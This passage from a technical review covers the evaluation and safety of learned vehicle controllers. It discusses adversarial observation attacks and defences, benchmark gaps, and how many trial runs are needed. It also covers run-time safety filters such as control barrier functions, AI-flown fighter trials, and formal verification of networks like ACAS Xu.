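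Simulations can also favour classical controllers, particularly MPC, by ignoring computing time. When Dao and colleagues added delays measured on real computers, three of four MPC versions failed with the delays of a desktop, and all four failed with those of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations removed the missed deadlines.

### Defences that do more harm than the attack

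*RoAd-RL*, published in June 2026, compares attacks and defences in two simulated tasks, landing a small spacecraft and driving on a motorway. For each task, the researchers trained one policy with PPO, one with SAC and one with DQN, which estimates the value of each available action. They then attacked the observations in three ways:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every observed number in one step, in the direction that most disturbs the policy.
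- Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes ten smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.
- The saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes only the two most influential numbers at each step.

The library has seven defences, all of which alter the observation before it reaches the policy. For example, smoothing averages the last three observations, squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels, clipping pulls back unusual values, and a detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted. The score is the average return over attack limits from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss in average return.

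| Policy and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Landing, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Clipping and the detector harmed the landing policies far more than any attack did. With the detector, DQN scored between −2.02 and −2.03 under all three attacks, which suggests that the detector itself was responsible. It may have flagged the spacecraft's normal rapid movements as an attack and left the policy with outdated readings.

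Smoothing was the best defence for landing. Against PGD, it recovered about 40 per cent of what the SAC policy had lost. It almost halved the score of the SAC motorway policy, which the attacks had not harmed, although the researchers describe smoothing's performance as consistently strong. Averaging three readings delays a steadily changing signal by one step, which may matter more to some policies than to others. Anyone adding a filter to a vehicle should first test it without an attack.

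The PPO landing policy is a real example of low degradation with poor performance. It had the lowest training reward of the three, yet it scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. The researchers attribute this to a weak policy that occasionally benefited from the disturbance. The PPO motorway policy scored exactly 1.000 under every reported attack and defence. Its actions may not have depended on its observations, as with the policy that always accelerated in an empty room.

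### What current benchmarks leave out

General robustness benchmarks contain few vehicles. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with changes to observations, rewards, actions and surroundings, but most involve robot arms, walking robots and mazes. The only road vehicle listed is a simple racing car seen from above. Chen and colleagues' larger library has the same racing car and a lunar lander. Neither benchmark has a drone, a fixed-wing aircraft or an underwater vehicle.

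Specialised benchmarks fill some of these gaps:

| Benchmark | Vehicles | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| *MarineGym*, by Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) | Five underwater vehicles | Simulated physics and task settings |
| *CAPE* (2026) | Racing cars | Noise in sensors, actuators and the vehicle model |
| *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) | Drones | Disturbances, uncertain physics, delayed actuators |

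The way a benchmark models disturbances can make them unrealistic. *CAPE* makes sensor noise proportional to the measured value, including the car's map coordinates, so the position error grows with distance from the map's origin, whereas a satellite receiver's error does not depend on where the origin is. With 1 per cent noise, the typical error along one axis is 10 cm when the car is 10 m from the origin and 1 m when it is 100 m away.

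Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable because the vehicles, tasks and disturbances differ. None of these benchmarks tests several hours of continuous operation with a draining battery and a drifting position estimate, a test that Xu and colleagues consider essential for underwater vehicles.

### How many runs are enough

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate p in n runs, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval:

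[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95 per cent interval. MonoRace's most reliable policy completed 38 of 43 flights, or 88 per cent, with an interval of about 75 to 95 per cent. The policy that completed five of seven flights has an interval of 36 to 92 per cent, so these flights do not show which policy finishes more often.

A failure rate needs an interval even when no failures were observed. Dao and colleagues saw no failures in 50 flights with any of their tuned controllers, which still allows a failure rate of up to 7.1 per cent for each.

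Small differences in crash counts are equally weak evidence. In Huang's turbulence tests, gust-trained policies crashed once in 50 flights and turbulence-trained policies four times. The confidence intervals for their crash rates are 0.4 to 10 per cent and 3 to 19 per cent. If both groups were equally likely to crash, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36 per cent of the time.

A team needs about 206 flights with each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 2 and 8 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the rates are equal. By the same standard, *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 runs per policy as the number needed to distinguish success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. To estimate a single rate near 50 per cent, *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 runs, which gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way.

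One way to reduce the number of runs needed is to test every controller with the same starting positions, wind and payload, and then analyse the difference on each pair of flights. For Dao and colleagues' tuned PID and LQR controllers, the separate error intervals overlapped, at 0.218 to 0.235 m for PID and 0.226 to 0.250 m for LQR. The paired difference was 0.012 m, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.020 m, so PID was slightly but reliably more accurate on those flights.

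Grading each run instead of marking it as a success or failure can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare controllers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparison of robot policies that needed 80 runs with pass-or-fail scoring and 18 with graded scores. Graded scores help to rank controllers, but they don't measure a crash rate.

Teams can also stop testing as soon as they have enough evidence, if they use a method designed for repeated checks, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). If they instead check an ordinary confidence interval after every flight and stop when it looks favourable, they will get too many false findings.

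Simulation can supplement a small number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine the two and still get a valid confidence interval for real performance. The basic idea is to run some conditions in both settings and use the difference to correct the simulated result. If a policy succeeds in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs, but its real success rate is 10 percentage points lower than its simulated rate across 40 matched pairs, the corrected estimate is 82 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs, so more simulation would hardly reduce it. Matched trials like those with the Kingfisher boat provide the data for such a correction.

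No interval accounts for differences between the trials and real use. The trials may also be too similar to one another. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can share an operator or a setup, so 50 flights on one calm morning provide less information than 50 flights spread over a season.

### Training seeds and test episodes

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. A training seed affects the network's initial weights and the experience it learns from, so each seed produces a different policy. An evaluation seed changes only the conditions in which a finished policy runs.

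Suppose a team trains five networks in the same way and flies each 100 times, with these invented results:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 100 flights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 27 |

The average crash rate is 6 per cent. Treating the 500 flights as independent gives an interval of about 4 to 8 per cent, but none of the five networks has a crash rate in that range. An estimate of how well the training method works rests on only five measurements, one per network, and the usual margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. If the team plans to deploy network 2, only that network's flights are relevant.

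*Physical AI* cites advice to report confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that one lucky or unlucky run doesn't dominate a ranking of training methods. But the interquartile mean is a poor measure of safety. Dropping the highest and lowest of these five results excludes network 5 and gives a crash rate of 1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues used five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per condition in their main tests. *RoAd-RL* covers 115,200 episodes but only six trained networks. Its three seeds vary the test conditions, so the results may not hold for other networks trained in the same way.

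### Tests that are too easy

A policy trained against one attack may have learned to resist only that attack. Fan and colleagues added random observation noise to driving policies that had trained against targeted false observations. The noise changed the IGCARL policy's actions by no more than 0.15, but it changed the DARRL policy's by more than 0.2 in a few cases. They conclude that DARRL's resistance to targeted errors does not carry over well to random ones. A few cases are weak evidence, but the test takes little effort to run and is worth repeating in other studies.

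A weak attack makes any controller look robust. In *RoAd-RL*, the one-step attack hurt the DQN landing policy more than the ten-step attack did (scores of 0.79 and 0.85, respectively), so the ten-step attack did not find the worst errors within its limit. *RoAd-RL* also computed its attacks without accounting for the defences, as did Mohan and colleagues in their test of three filters. A tester should try several attacks, account for the defence when computing them, and raise the limit until the controller fails, because a controller that never fails may indicate a broken attack.

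A test in the training simulator can also be too easy. Kunapuli and colleagues trained and tuned some controllers in a simulator whose motors responded instantly, then tested them with motor delay and thrust limits. The learned policy's error was 0.86 m, compared with 0.23 m for the geometric controller. Policies trained with realistic motors had an error of 0.16 m. A test in the simple simulator would have favoured the learned policy without revealing this weakness.

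Filatov and colleagues found a similar reversal when they added the sensor noise and radio delay of a small real drone. Across five scenarios, the default PID controller succeeded in every run, while the learned controller succeeded in 73 per cent. The learned controller failed every time it had to hover, and its training had not included hovering with noisy measurements.

### A short checklist

These questions apply both to planning an evaluation and to reading one:

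1. Does the report give the test conditions in physical units, and did the team choose them before seeing the results?
2. Does it give absolute performance with and without disturbances, and with each defence switched on but no attack?
3. Does it count crashed runs, and report the worst runs and the control effort as well as the average?
4. Did every controller get the same information, objective and test conditions, and a comparable search for good settings?
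5. How many networks did the team train, and how many times did it run each one?
6. Do the confidence intervals support the claimed difference?
7. Did the team use disturbances and attacks that were absent from training, and did any of them make the controller fail?
8. Did the controller run in a second simulator or on the real vehicle, with realistic delays?

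## Limiting a learned controller at run time

A learned policy that passes every test can still fail, so a team using one on an expensive vehicle usually wants a safeguard against its mistakes. Run-time assurance is a simpler, trusted component that monitors the policy while the vehicle operates. It checks whether each action the policy proposes would bring the vehicle too close to a safety limit. If so, a backup controller takes over, or the software changes the action just enough to make it safe.

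The policy can then be wrong without causing an accident, provided that the monitor, the backup and the information they use are right.

### Switching to a backup

Engineers call the switching version a Simplex design. It relies on a recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. At each control step, the software does the following:

1. It takes the policy's proposed action.
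2. It uses a model to predict where the vehicle could be one step later, allowing for every disturbance in the perturbation set.
3. It carries out the action if all of those states are recoverable, and otherwise hands control to the backup.

A vehicle that starts in the recoverable set stays there, because every accepted action keeps it inside, as does the backup. This holds for any action the policy proposes, so the guarantee requires no proof about the network.

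The design also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may output the same action again, causing the vehicle to switch between the two controllers several times a second. Designers therefore usually require a larger safety margin for returning control to the policy than for taking it away.

The backup often performs a simple fallback manoeuvre, which has dangers of its own:

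| Vehicle | Common fallback | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake to a stop in its lane | A lorry is close behind |
| Multirotor drone | Hover, then land | The wind is too strong, or people are below |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Level the wings and climb | There is high ground ahead, or too little airspeed |
| Submersible | Float to the surface | There is ice or a ship overhead |

A backup controller is still limited by the vehicle's control authority. Huang's geometric controller would be a reasonable backup for the racing drone, but switching to it would not save the 27-gram drone in a 12 m/s wind, where every controller failed.

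### How much room a car needs

A car travelling at speed v that can decelerate at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 15 m/s, with a deceleration of 7.6 m/s², that is 225/15.2 = 14.8 m.

Suppose a filter lets the policy drive towards a stationary obstacle until the measured gap is 14.8 m, and then brakes fully. With a perfect sensor and instant brakes, the car just stops in time. If the sensor overstates the gap by 6 m, the true gap is only 8.8 m when braking starts, and the car hits the obstacle at √(225 − 2 × 7.6 × 8.8) = 9.6 m/s, or 34 km/h. To allow for that error, the filter has to act at a measured gap of 20.8 m. Other allowances increase the distance further:

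| What the filter allows for | Measured gap at which it must brake |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.8 m |
| Sensor error of 6 m | 20.8 m |
| The same, plus a reaction delay of 0.2 s | 23.8 m |
| The same, on a wet road with 4 m/s² of braking | 37.1 m |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed until it brakes. If the filter checks ten times a second and the policy can accelerate at 7.6 m/s², the car may gain 0.76 m/s and cover 1.5 m before the next check. The distance covered and the longer braking distance at the higher speed alone add 3.1 m to the basic 14.8 m. The filter must therefore check the state that the action would lead to, because a car that can stop in time now may be unable to a tenth of a second later.

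### Control barrier functions

A simple switch lets the car drive normally up to the limit and then brakes as hard as possible. A control barrier function (CBF) allows an earlier and gentler correction. It is a formula h(x) that is positive when the vehicle's state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts an action u only if it satisfies the barrier inequality

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α × h(x)

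where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so a vehicle that starts safe stays safe.

At each step, the software looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed:

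minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α × h(x) and the actuators' limits

For most vehicle models, ḣ depends linearly on the action, so the problem is a small quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that an onboard computer can solve quickly. If the policy's action already satisfies the inequality, the filter does not change it.

For the car, with d as the measured gap and 6 m allowed for sensor error, a suitable function is

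h = d − 6 − v²/(2b)

The gap shrinks at speed v, and an acceleration a lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of va/b. The inequality therefore becomes

a ≤ b × (αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, a policy that asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² gets the following:

| Measured gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 24.2 m | 4.7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
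| 40 m | 19.2 m | 2.1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 9.2 m | −2.9 m/s² | −2.9 m/s² |
| 25 m | 4.2 m | −5.5 m/s² | −5.5 m/s² |
| 20.8 m | 0 m | −7.6 m/s² | −7.6 m/s² |

A smaller α makes the filter act sooner. With α = 0.5, it already requires braking at 2.7 m/s² when the gap is 40 m.

The function h has to include the stopping distance. If h were d − 6, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The inequality would then hold or fail regardless of how hard the car braked at that moment.

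For a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, engineers can instead use a shield, which removes the unsafe actions from the list. The policy then takes the best remaining action. The safety mask in He and colleagues' driving study worked this way.

### Wrong measurements and wrong models

The filter's guarantee applies to the state it calculates from the sensors, which may be wrong. The policy and the filter often use the same sensors, so an attacker who falsifies the distance reading misleads both. A fixed margin does not cover the growing error of a frozen sensor, so the filter needs an independent measurement to detect the fault.

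Sensor delay causes errors too. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, by Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), gives estimated sensor delays for a business jet, from under 1 millisecond for control surface positions to 300 milliseconds for airspeed and altitude. At a descent rate of 20 m/s, the jet would be 6 m below its altitude reading.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate model. Suppose the car's filter assumes 7.6 m/s² of braking but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². Even with a perfect distance sensor and a full 20.8 m to stop in, the car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s.

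A robust barrier deals with this by requiring the inequality to hold for the worst disturbance w in a stated set W:

minimum over w in W of ḣ(x, u, w) ≥ −α × h(x)

For the car, this means assuming the weakest braking that the designer considers possible. The guarantee then covers wet roads, but it covers ice only if W includes ice. The car must also keep the longer distance on dry roads, unless it can measure the grip.

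### When no action is safe

The optimisation sometimes has no solution. A car with a cyclist ahead and a lorry close behind may have no acceleration that satisfies both barriers. Designers often let the software violate a barrier for a large penalty, so that it still returns the least bad action, but the vehicle then has no safety guarantee in the situation the filter was meant for. It is better to keep the car out of such positions by planning further ahead, for example by slowing down before the lorry gets close.

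Looking further ahead makes the vehicle more cautious. A driver who insists on a 37 m gap may make little progress if other cars constantly move into it. Xu and colleagues raise a related objection for underwater vehicles, that safety layers added after mission planning don't account for effects that build up over a long dive. A cautious correction may use energy, lengthen the mission or reduce what the sensors can detect, and poorer sensing then makes the next correction less reliable. A filter that checks only the next second would not detect this, so battery reserve and position error need separate limits.

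Training the policy with the filter in place can reduce the number of corrections, because the policy learns which actions the filter will change. The policy can also learn to depend on the filter. For example, a policy rewarded for speed may drive at full speed and leave the braking to the filter. A small penalty for each correction discourages this. The team should still test the policy with the filter switched off, to find out how much of the safety comes from the policy and how much from the filter.

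### Measuring what a filter does

A filter can be evaluated by its intervention rate, which is how often it changes an action, and its violation rate, which is how often the vehicle still breaks a safety limit. In an invented example, a car breaks its distance limit on 40 of 1,000 test trips without a filter and on 2 of 1,000 with one, and the filter intervenes on 600 trips. The filter has prevented about 38 violations and intervened on about 16 trips for each one prevented. Reporting only the violation rate would hide how often the filter disturbed ordinary driving.

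Published results often allow only part of this calculation. He and colleagues, for example, left their mask on in every test.

Some papers do report results with and without simpler run-time measures. More runs succeeded with MonoRace's accelerometer check than without it, and the same was true of AquaOrbit's fallback of holding still. The detector in *RoAd-RL*, however, harmed the landing policies more than it helped them.

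### The X-62A dogfights

The best-known flights of learned controllers on a full-size aircraft used a form of the switching design. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Space Daily, four teams supplied algorithms, and a safety pilot was on board to take control. The first agents flew in December 2022 against computer-generated opponents, and the Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could swap teams' algorithms in minutes. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16 at close range. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air.

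Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that AI agents beat human pilots in all five fights in early simulations, before they had trained to follow safety rules.

The X-62A already had "safety trips", which disconnect an experimental controller when the aircraft gets too close to a limit, and the test team left them unchanged when the agents flew. One of the team's safety pilots told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The tests also had rules for breaking off a fight. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the contractors, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet (3,048 m) as an example.

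Such a floor works like the car's stopping distance. A jet that dives vertically at 250 m/s and can curve its path with an acceleration of 40 m/s² loses about 250²/40 = 1,560 m before it is level. If the pilot takes two seconds to react, it loses another 500 m. (The speed and acceleration are illustrative.)

Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots could switch off the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a pilot who noticed a wrong turn at that point would have had about 1.1 seconds to act, so the automatic limits and the careful choice of manoeuvres mattered more than human reactions. The team had worked up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks.

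The absence of takeovers is encouraging, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of fights and the number of times a safety trip operated. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same version of the controller.

### Later air-combat trials

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. Helsing says it trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. In tests of combat beyond visual range, the agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take over at any time, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. Airframer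 reports that the opponent in the third flight was a real Gripen D, and that the team varied the speeds, angles and starting positions.

Accounts differ on how much the Centaur agent flew the Gripen E. Saab's announcement, published by ASDNews as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), describes three flights in which Centaur had control of the aircraft. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports that the first two took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. This matters for safety evidence because a pilot who carries out the agent's commands can also refuse them.

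The X-62A returned to testing with new sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents used a live infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. Using real sensor data is harder than receiving a target's position from a data link. The figure counts only completed intercepts, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

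A second series of flights that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested the filter itself. It included safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Comparing intervention and violation rates with the rules on and off would show how well the rules work.

By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an add-on kit called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The agency's programme manager said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

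### A control law that learned in the air

Konatala and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology published much more about failures. Their aircraft was a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that nonetheless meets CS-25, the European certification standard for large aeroplanes.

Their control law uses reinforcement learning but not a deep network. It estimates future cost with a quadratic formula, which has fewer parameters, is easier to interpret and needs less data. It learned during the flight, without any earlier training or model of the aircraft, and the team reset it after every trial. For the first 20 seconds or so, preset movements of the control surfaces disturbed the aircraft while the software fitted this equation a thousand times a second:

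next change in motion = F × last change in motion + G × change in control surface

F describes how the aircraft moves without control inputs, and G describes how strongly it responds to its controls. The software then used both to learn which control movements make the aircraft follow a commanded pitch or roll rate with the lowest penalty.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list all 36 trials. Seven failed:

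| Test | Trials | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, with learning in separate stages | 7 | 2 |
| Roll, with learning in separate stages | 3 | 3 |
| Pitch and roll, with continuous learning, August 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Roll, flaps and landing gear left alone, December 2023 | 9 | 0 |
| Roll, landing gear or flaps (to 15°) moved during the trial | 4 | 0 |
| Roll, flaps moved to 40° during the trial | 2 | 2 |

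In both failed pitch trials, G in the fitted model had the wrong sign, so the controller at first moved the elevator the wrong way and the aircraft left its normal flight condition. With learning in stages, the software had already frozen the faulty values and could not correct them. Engineers know the correct sign in advance, so a monitor could have rejected the model before the controller took over. Konatala and colleagues suggest penalising wrong signs during fitting, or fitting the model less often to reduce the effect of sensor noise.

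People did much of the monitoring in these flights. One laptop showed whether the model's predictions matched the aircraft's measured motion, and engineers could disengage the controller from a second laptop. The trial table lists the outcomes but not who ended each failed trial or how quickly.

In the tests, the controller handled only pitch or roll at a time, with the other control surfaces held still, and followed automatic commands instead of a pilot's. It corrected errors in the rate of rotation but not in the angle, so the aircraft could finish a manoeuvre still tilted, and a separate layer would have to limit the bank angle.

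The two failures with flaps are the most relevant to emergencies. When the pilots extended the flaps to 40° before the controller took over, it coped, though with slight oscillation. It failed both times they moved the flaps to 40° while it was flying. The team developed the method for faults that change an aircraft's behaviour in flight, but has not yet tested it with an engine failure or in turbulence.

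## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no one tested. For a learned controller, the property can be one of three different claims:

| Claim | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small input errors change the action little | The network alone | Whether the action was right to begin with |
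| The total reward stays above a bound | The network in the conditions of the test runs | How any single run will end |
| The vehicle never enters an unsafe state | The network and a model of the vehicle | Whether the model is accurate |

Verification starts from a finished network with fixed weights. A proof about the training method does not by itself establish properties of the network it produces. For example, Nie and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to the best policy against the worst action errors, but the theorem assumes exact calculations. Their software only approximates the worst error, so the theorem does not guarantee how the finished network will behave.

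### Bounding an output by hand

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, measured as 1.0 and 0.5, and each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1. The true x₁ then lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the true x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂), and its output is 1 − 0.5h.

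1. The smallest possible sum is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 0, and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.
2. The unit therefore lies in [0, 1].
3. The output lies in [0.5, 1].

If the output is a braking command, with 1 as full braking, the car brakes at half strength or more under every permitted error. The command at the measured values is 0.75, so no permitted error can change it by more than 0.25.

These bounds are exact, but they loosen in deeper networks because the intervals don't capture how the units depend on one another. Suppose two units compute max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂), each with the interval [0, 1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives [−1, 1]. Each further layer can loosen the bounds more.

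Straight lines preserve some of the dependence. If a unit's sum z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies between

u/(u − l) × z and u/(u − l) × (z − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, a sum of 0 gives a true output of 0, while the lines allow anything from 0 to 0.5. If larger input errors double the range of z, the gap between the lines also doubles, and more units have sums that could be either negative or positive. A unit whose sum cannot be negative outputs that sum unchanged, so this method gives the correct answer of 0 in the subtraction example.

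### Exact solvers

An exact solver avoids these approximations by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and once every unit's case is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations that standard software can solve. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

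The solver searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated set that breaks the property. In the small braking network, a search for an output below 0.6 finds x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.4, which give 0.5. A search for an output below 0.5 rules out every case, which proves that the car brakes at half strength or more for every input in the set.

Reluplex avoids checking most of the cases. It looks for values that satisfy the linear equations, lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, and then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple test questions within the four-hour limit, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

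### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. These networks did not come from deep reinforcement learning. Engineers first filled a table of scores using dynamic programming, which uses a model to calculate the value of each action in each state. The table covers 120 million combinations of distance, directions, speeds, time until the aircraft reach the same height, and previous advice. It scores five options for each combination: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

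The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for existing certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. They penalised errors more heavily if the errors could change the preferred advice, which raised the share of the table's turning advice that the network preserved from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most safety and operational measures.

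The finished networks have the same form as a DQN policy, with one score per action, so the same solvers work on both. Katz and colleagues examined 45 of them, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. These are seven of their ten properties:

| Situation and property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
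| Similar: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

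The solver also proved the other three properties, each for a single network, in 83 hours.

The last failure in the table was a real fault in the network. The solver found an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were due to a fault in the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable.

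Katz and colleagues also checked whether small input errors could change one network's advice at five chosen points. At one point, an error of 0.05 in the network's input values could change the advice, but an error of 0.025 could not. At another point, even an error of 0.1 could not change the advice. Proving this took four hours, while the proof for an error of 0.01 at the same point took six seconds.

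### Faster solvers and rounding errors

An annual competition compares verification tools on standard questions and equally priced computers. The tool α,β-CROWN came first of seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and first of 13 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It uses a graphics card to calculate linear bounds and adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds. If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits the problem into parts and bounds each separately.

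The ACAS Xu networks are still among the competition's benchmarks. The time limits for a benchmark's questions may total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex took 110 hours on one property. Tools score 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong one.

Rounding makes some answers hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the limits exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

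Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on the software that runs the network. Katz and colleagues state that Reluplex limits rounding errors but doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct despite them. A property proved for a vehicle's network should hold with some margin, because the onboard chip may round differently from the computer that checked the proof.

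### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A proof that small errors could change the action doesn't tell the vehicle what to do instead. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the bounds to choose the action while the vehicle is moving. Their method works with DQN. For each action, the software calculates a guaranteed minimum of the network's reward estimate over all the true states that fit the sensor reading, and it takes the action with the highest minimum. (They call the method CARRL, but it is unrelated to the driving method of that name.)

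In this invented example, a robot has to pass a pedestrian whose position is uncertain:

| Action | Estimate at the measured position | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| Turn left | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Ordinary DQN goes straight, while certified action selection turns left. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) also gives a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state, as estimated by the network. The limit is the highest upper bound among the actions minus the chosen action's lower bound, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

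They tested the method in simulation with a robot that moved at 1 m/s and chose between 11 changes of heading. The network had two layers of 64 units. Allowing for a larger position error reduced collisions under both noise and attack, but above about 0.2 m the average reward fell sharply. With an allowance of 2 m, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Each decision took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for ordinary DQN. Tighter bounds, which took longer to compute, led to the same action more than 99 per cent of the time when the allowance was below 0.1 m.

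The guarantee applies to the network's estimates, not to the reward the robot receives. If the network overestimates the reward for steering through a narrow gap, the guaranteed minimum for that action may also be too high. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training produces perfect estimates, and they suggest that the robot ran away partly because its estimates were poor in states it had rarely visited. The method also needs a list of separate actions, so it does not directly apply to a drone policy that sets continuous motor speeds.

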